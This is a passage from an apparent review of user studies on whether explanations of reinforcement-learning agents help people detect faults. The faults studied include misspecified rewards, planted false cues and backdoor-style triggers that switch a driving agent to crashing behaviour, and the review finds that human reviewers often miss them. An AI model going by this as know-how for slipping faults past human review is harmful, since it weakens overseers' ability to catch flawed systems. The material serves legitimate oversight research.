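Only the video worked clearly better than guessing for every goal. The reward chart did well for the agent that sought to die, at 50.5%, because it was the only agent that expected negative rewards. For the other three goals, the chart averaged about 30%. Saliency maps, which had also made the Pong agents look sound, did no better than guessing. No participant got more than nine of the 16 questions right.

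The agent that sought to die is the closest of the four to reward misspecification, since no ordinary player would want that behavior. Even with the video, participants identified its goal only about 45% of the time. In 21 answers, they thought it was trying to survive.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, except with the video. With the description of the next action, they were right in 20.8% of the answers they felt very confident about and 28.6% of those they felt unconfident about. With the video, accuracy rose from 31.2% for unconfident answers to 60.3% for very confident ones. Participants also rated their understanding of the video and the next-action description almost equally, although they were right nearly twice as often with the video.

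This result is a reason to be cautious about the INTERPRETER survey, in which 19 practitioners gave their opinions of Pong policies but did not look for faults. Kohler and colleagues call the survey limited and suggest repeating it with a wider range of users.

The Ms. Pac-Man study does not show how people would do with a readable policy, because none of its four explanations was a rule list or a tree. Each explanation concerned a single moment, whereas a tree covers every situation. But the participants' task was easier than noticing an unexpected goal, because they chose from four goals and knew that the right one was listed.

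### When nobody mentions the false cue

Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 people, using the networks they had trained to depend on planted signals. About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a model that recognized dog breeds for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one group about possible false cues but not the other.

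Participants saw either only the model's predictions or one of three kinds of explanation: a saliency map, a ranking of named concepts by their influence on the model, or the training images that most affected a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Not told: sound model | Not told: faulty model | Told: sound model | Told: faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
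| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No group clearly rejected the faulty model without a warning, and people who were warned rejected it only when they saw the named concepts. Even without a warning, saliency maps and named concepts lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3. But a rating of 3 is neutral, and a developer who is unsure may deploy the model anyway. Training images lowered the sound model's rating too, so they made people more doubtful without helping them tell the models apart.

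Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that people can miss evidence of a false cue in an explanation. They replaced the human reader with a classifier. For each type of planted cue (a small square, a stripe or random noise), they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. The classifier learned from the explanations of 70 networks of each kind and judged explanations from the remaining 60. The score was the classifier's accuracy, and guessing would give 50%.

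On one set of simple computer-generated images, the classifier was 72% to 83% accurate with saliency maps and 80% to 89% accurate with influential training images. On another set, it was 99% to 100% accurate with saliency maps. It was almost as accurate on that second set when the image lacked the cue and belonged to a class unrelated to it, although Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in those maps that would alert a person.

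The reply weakens the claim that such explanations are uninformative, but it does not give a developer a working detector. The classifier was trained on 140 networks with known labels, half of which had the cue it was meant to detect. A developer with one new network and an unknown fault has no such training set. The language models that read evolved programs need no examples of the exploit, but they miss an unknown share of faults.

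A short decision tree leaves little room for this kind of hidden evidence because every condition is visible. Readers are more likely to have trouble recognizing that a condition is wrong.

### Reward bars and a fault that play did not reveal

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), some participants found a fault that nobody had asked them to look for. The 124 participants, none of whom had taken a course in AI, watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it chose one of four targets to attack. The agent gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damaging friends.

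One group saw only the game. A second also saw saliency maps, a third saw reward bars, and a fourth saw both. The bars divided the agent's estimate of future reward into six types, such as damage to an enemy fort or to a friendly one:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is the total estimate and each term covers one type of reward.

The bars showed that the agent expected heavy penalties for hurting friends even when it was about to attack an enemy. This was wrong because the trained agent never seemed to attack a friend when it had another choice. The error came from the training method, SARSA, which estimates the value of the agent's behavior during training, including the random moves it makes to explore. The random moves stopped once training ended, but the estimates still accounted for them.

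A rough calculation shows how large such an error can be. Suppose one move in ten is random, one target in four is a friend, and hitting a friend costs 100 points. The expected loss on each future move is then 0.1 × 0.25 × 100 = 2.5 points. With the study's discount factor of 0.9, the losses over a long future add up to 2.5 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 22.5 points, none of which the trained agent would lose through random moves.

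When the researchers asked participants to explain how the agent worked, eight described this fault, and all eight had seen the reward bars. If about half the participants saw the bars and the bars made no difference, the chance that all eight had seen them would be about 1 in 256. This is good evidence that the bars helped, but only about one in eight of the people who saw them mentioned the fault.

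More information did not always help. People who saw both the maps and the bars described the agent significantly better than people who saw only the game. But at three of the 14 decisions, they were the worst at predicting the agent's next action, and people who saw only the game were the best. They also ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Anderson and colleagues attribute this to information overload, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues give the same explanation for their results with the apartment formula.

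### Finding the cause of a known failure

People do much better when they know that something has gone wrong and the explanation points to the cause. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, showed 70 participants videos of agents failing to make coffee properly in a simulated kitchen. The researchers had trained the agents in an unchanging kitchen, then altered one object. Participants had to identify which object had changed and how, from 16 possible combinations.

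All participants saw the video and four snapshots from it. Thirty-seven of them, chosen at random, also saw a generated image beside each snapshot, showing how the world would have needed to look for the agent to take the right action.

| What the researchers changed | Correct with explanation | Correct without explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe did not need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an object it needed | 86% | 33% |
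| Blocked access to an object it needed | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an object it needed | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 64.86% | 26.52% |

The explanations did not slow people down. Participants took about three and a half minutes per case in both groups.

The fault in the first row is the closest to a shortcut. An agent that fails when an unnecessary object disappears must have come to depend on that object, much as the DistShift agent depended on the wall. This fault was also the hardest to diagnose. Ten of the 37 people with explanations found the cause, compared with one of the 33 without.

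This method is less promising for detecting a misspecified reward. The generated images helped because the agent's expectations differed from its actual surroundings, and a person could compare the two. An agent that exploits a bad reward may have accurate expectations, so a person would see no difference.

In an experiment described in *ACTER* (2024), the kind of explanation participants saw made no measurable difference to how often they identified the right correction. Participants studied car crashes on a simulated highway. One group saw explanations of how the driver could have acted differently beforehand, and another saw explanations that suggested nothing the driver could do. Participants then judged ten new crashes without explanations. The first group identified the right correction in 42.59% of cases and the second in 42.22%.

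### Experiments with planted faults

Several researchers have planted faults in agents, which lets them count how many people find them. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson and colleagues (2021) asked people without machine learning expertise which of two Space Invaders agents was flawed. Participants judged both agents with and without altered game images that showed what would have made the agent act differently.

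*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) shows what such images look like for a Space Invaders agent that could not see its own laser cannon. The cannon stays in the same place in every generated image, even when the image makes the agent do the opposite of what it did before, whereas images generated for a normal agent sometimes show the cannon in a new position. The sign of the fault is therefore a missing change, which is easy to overlook, like the missing diver rules in Seaquest.

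*ASQ-IT* (2023) and *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describe a fault that appears only under a particular condition. The researchers combined two highway-driving policies. The agent drove normally until a trigger occurred, such as being in the second lane above another car, then switched to a policy that favored the top lane or tried to hit other cars. Participants searched for the trigger by requesting clips of the agent's behavior. In the first task, they chose from a list of four possible triggers.

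In a repair experiment reported in *Interactive Explanations* (2021), 13 people who were not experts in reinforcement learning fixed a bot that played Super Mario Bros. One of its bugs made Mario run into enemies when there were coins above him. The participants knew that the bot could not finish the level, so they did not have to discover that it was faulty.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) comes closer to studying a misspecified reward. Its participants corrected a robot arm whose reward did not properly account for a nearby person or a laptop. The study compares how well people's demonstrations repair the reward when they are told which feature it handles badly and when they watch the robot's behavior. Because the explanation names the faulty feature, the study tests whether people can use a diagnosis rather than whether they can find the fault themselves.

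### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have given people a readable policy with a planted reward fault and counted how many noticed it. The existing studies supply most of the parts for one:

1. Researchers choose a small, unfamiliar game, so that participants have not read about its faults. They train some trees on a sound reward and others on a reward whose best policy defeats the aim, like the +20 pit in the grid world.
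2. They run every tree to confirm which ones are faulty. They also include shortcuts, and some sound trees with strange-looking conditions.
3. They match the sound and faulty trees for size and for score on the reward used in training, so that neither gives the answer away.
4. They randomly assign participants to read a tree, watch ordinary play or design their own tests in altered games, with the same time limit for all.
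5. Participants say whether they would deploy the policy. If not, they explain in their own words what is wrong. Only then do they predict the policy's actions in a few situations.
6. Graders who do not know which group a participant was in check each explanation against the planted fault.

Asking people to predict a tree's output as well as judge the tree would show whether those who can follow it are better at finding its faults. The predictions should come last, because simulating the model in the apartment experiments may have drawn people's own answers toward its errors.

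Every participant would need a plain statement of the aim, but only half should see the reward function. Seeing the function might help readers notice that it rewards the wrong thing. It might also lead them to judge each rule by the reward instead of the aim and approve it, as someone might approve the punching rule in Kangaroo. Published cases don't show which effect is stronger, because the researchers usually knew both the aim and the reward.

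The researchers could also vary how often a fault appears and how large the tree is. A trigger like the one in the driving studies could be set to occur in one episode in 100, to test whether people notice rare faults more reliably by reading the tree than by watching episodes. Using trees with 4, 16 and 64 leaves would show how quickly trees become too hard to follow as they grow.

False alarms would matter as much as correct objections. Suppose readers object to 60% of the faulty policies and 20% of the sound ones. If half the policies in the experiment are faulty, 75% of the objections will be correct. But if only one policy in 20 is faulty in practice, then among 1,000 policies the readers will raise 30 correct objections and 190 false ones, so only 14% will be correct.

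The experiment would need more participants than the survey, which had 19 practitioners. If 40% of people find the fault by watching and 60% by reading, and each person judges one faulty policy, the researchers would need about 97 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Participants should be able to read code, and some should know the task well, since a developer would not rely on laypeople who have only a few minutes.
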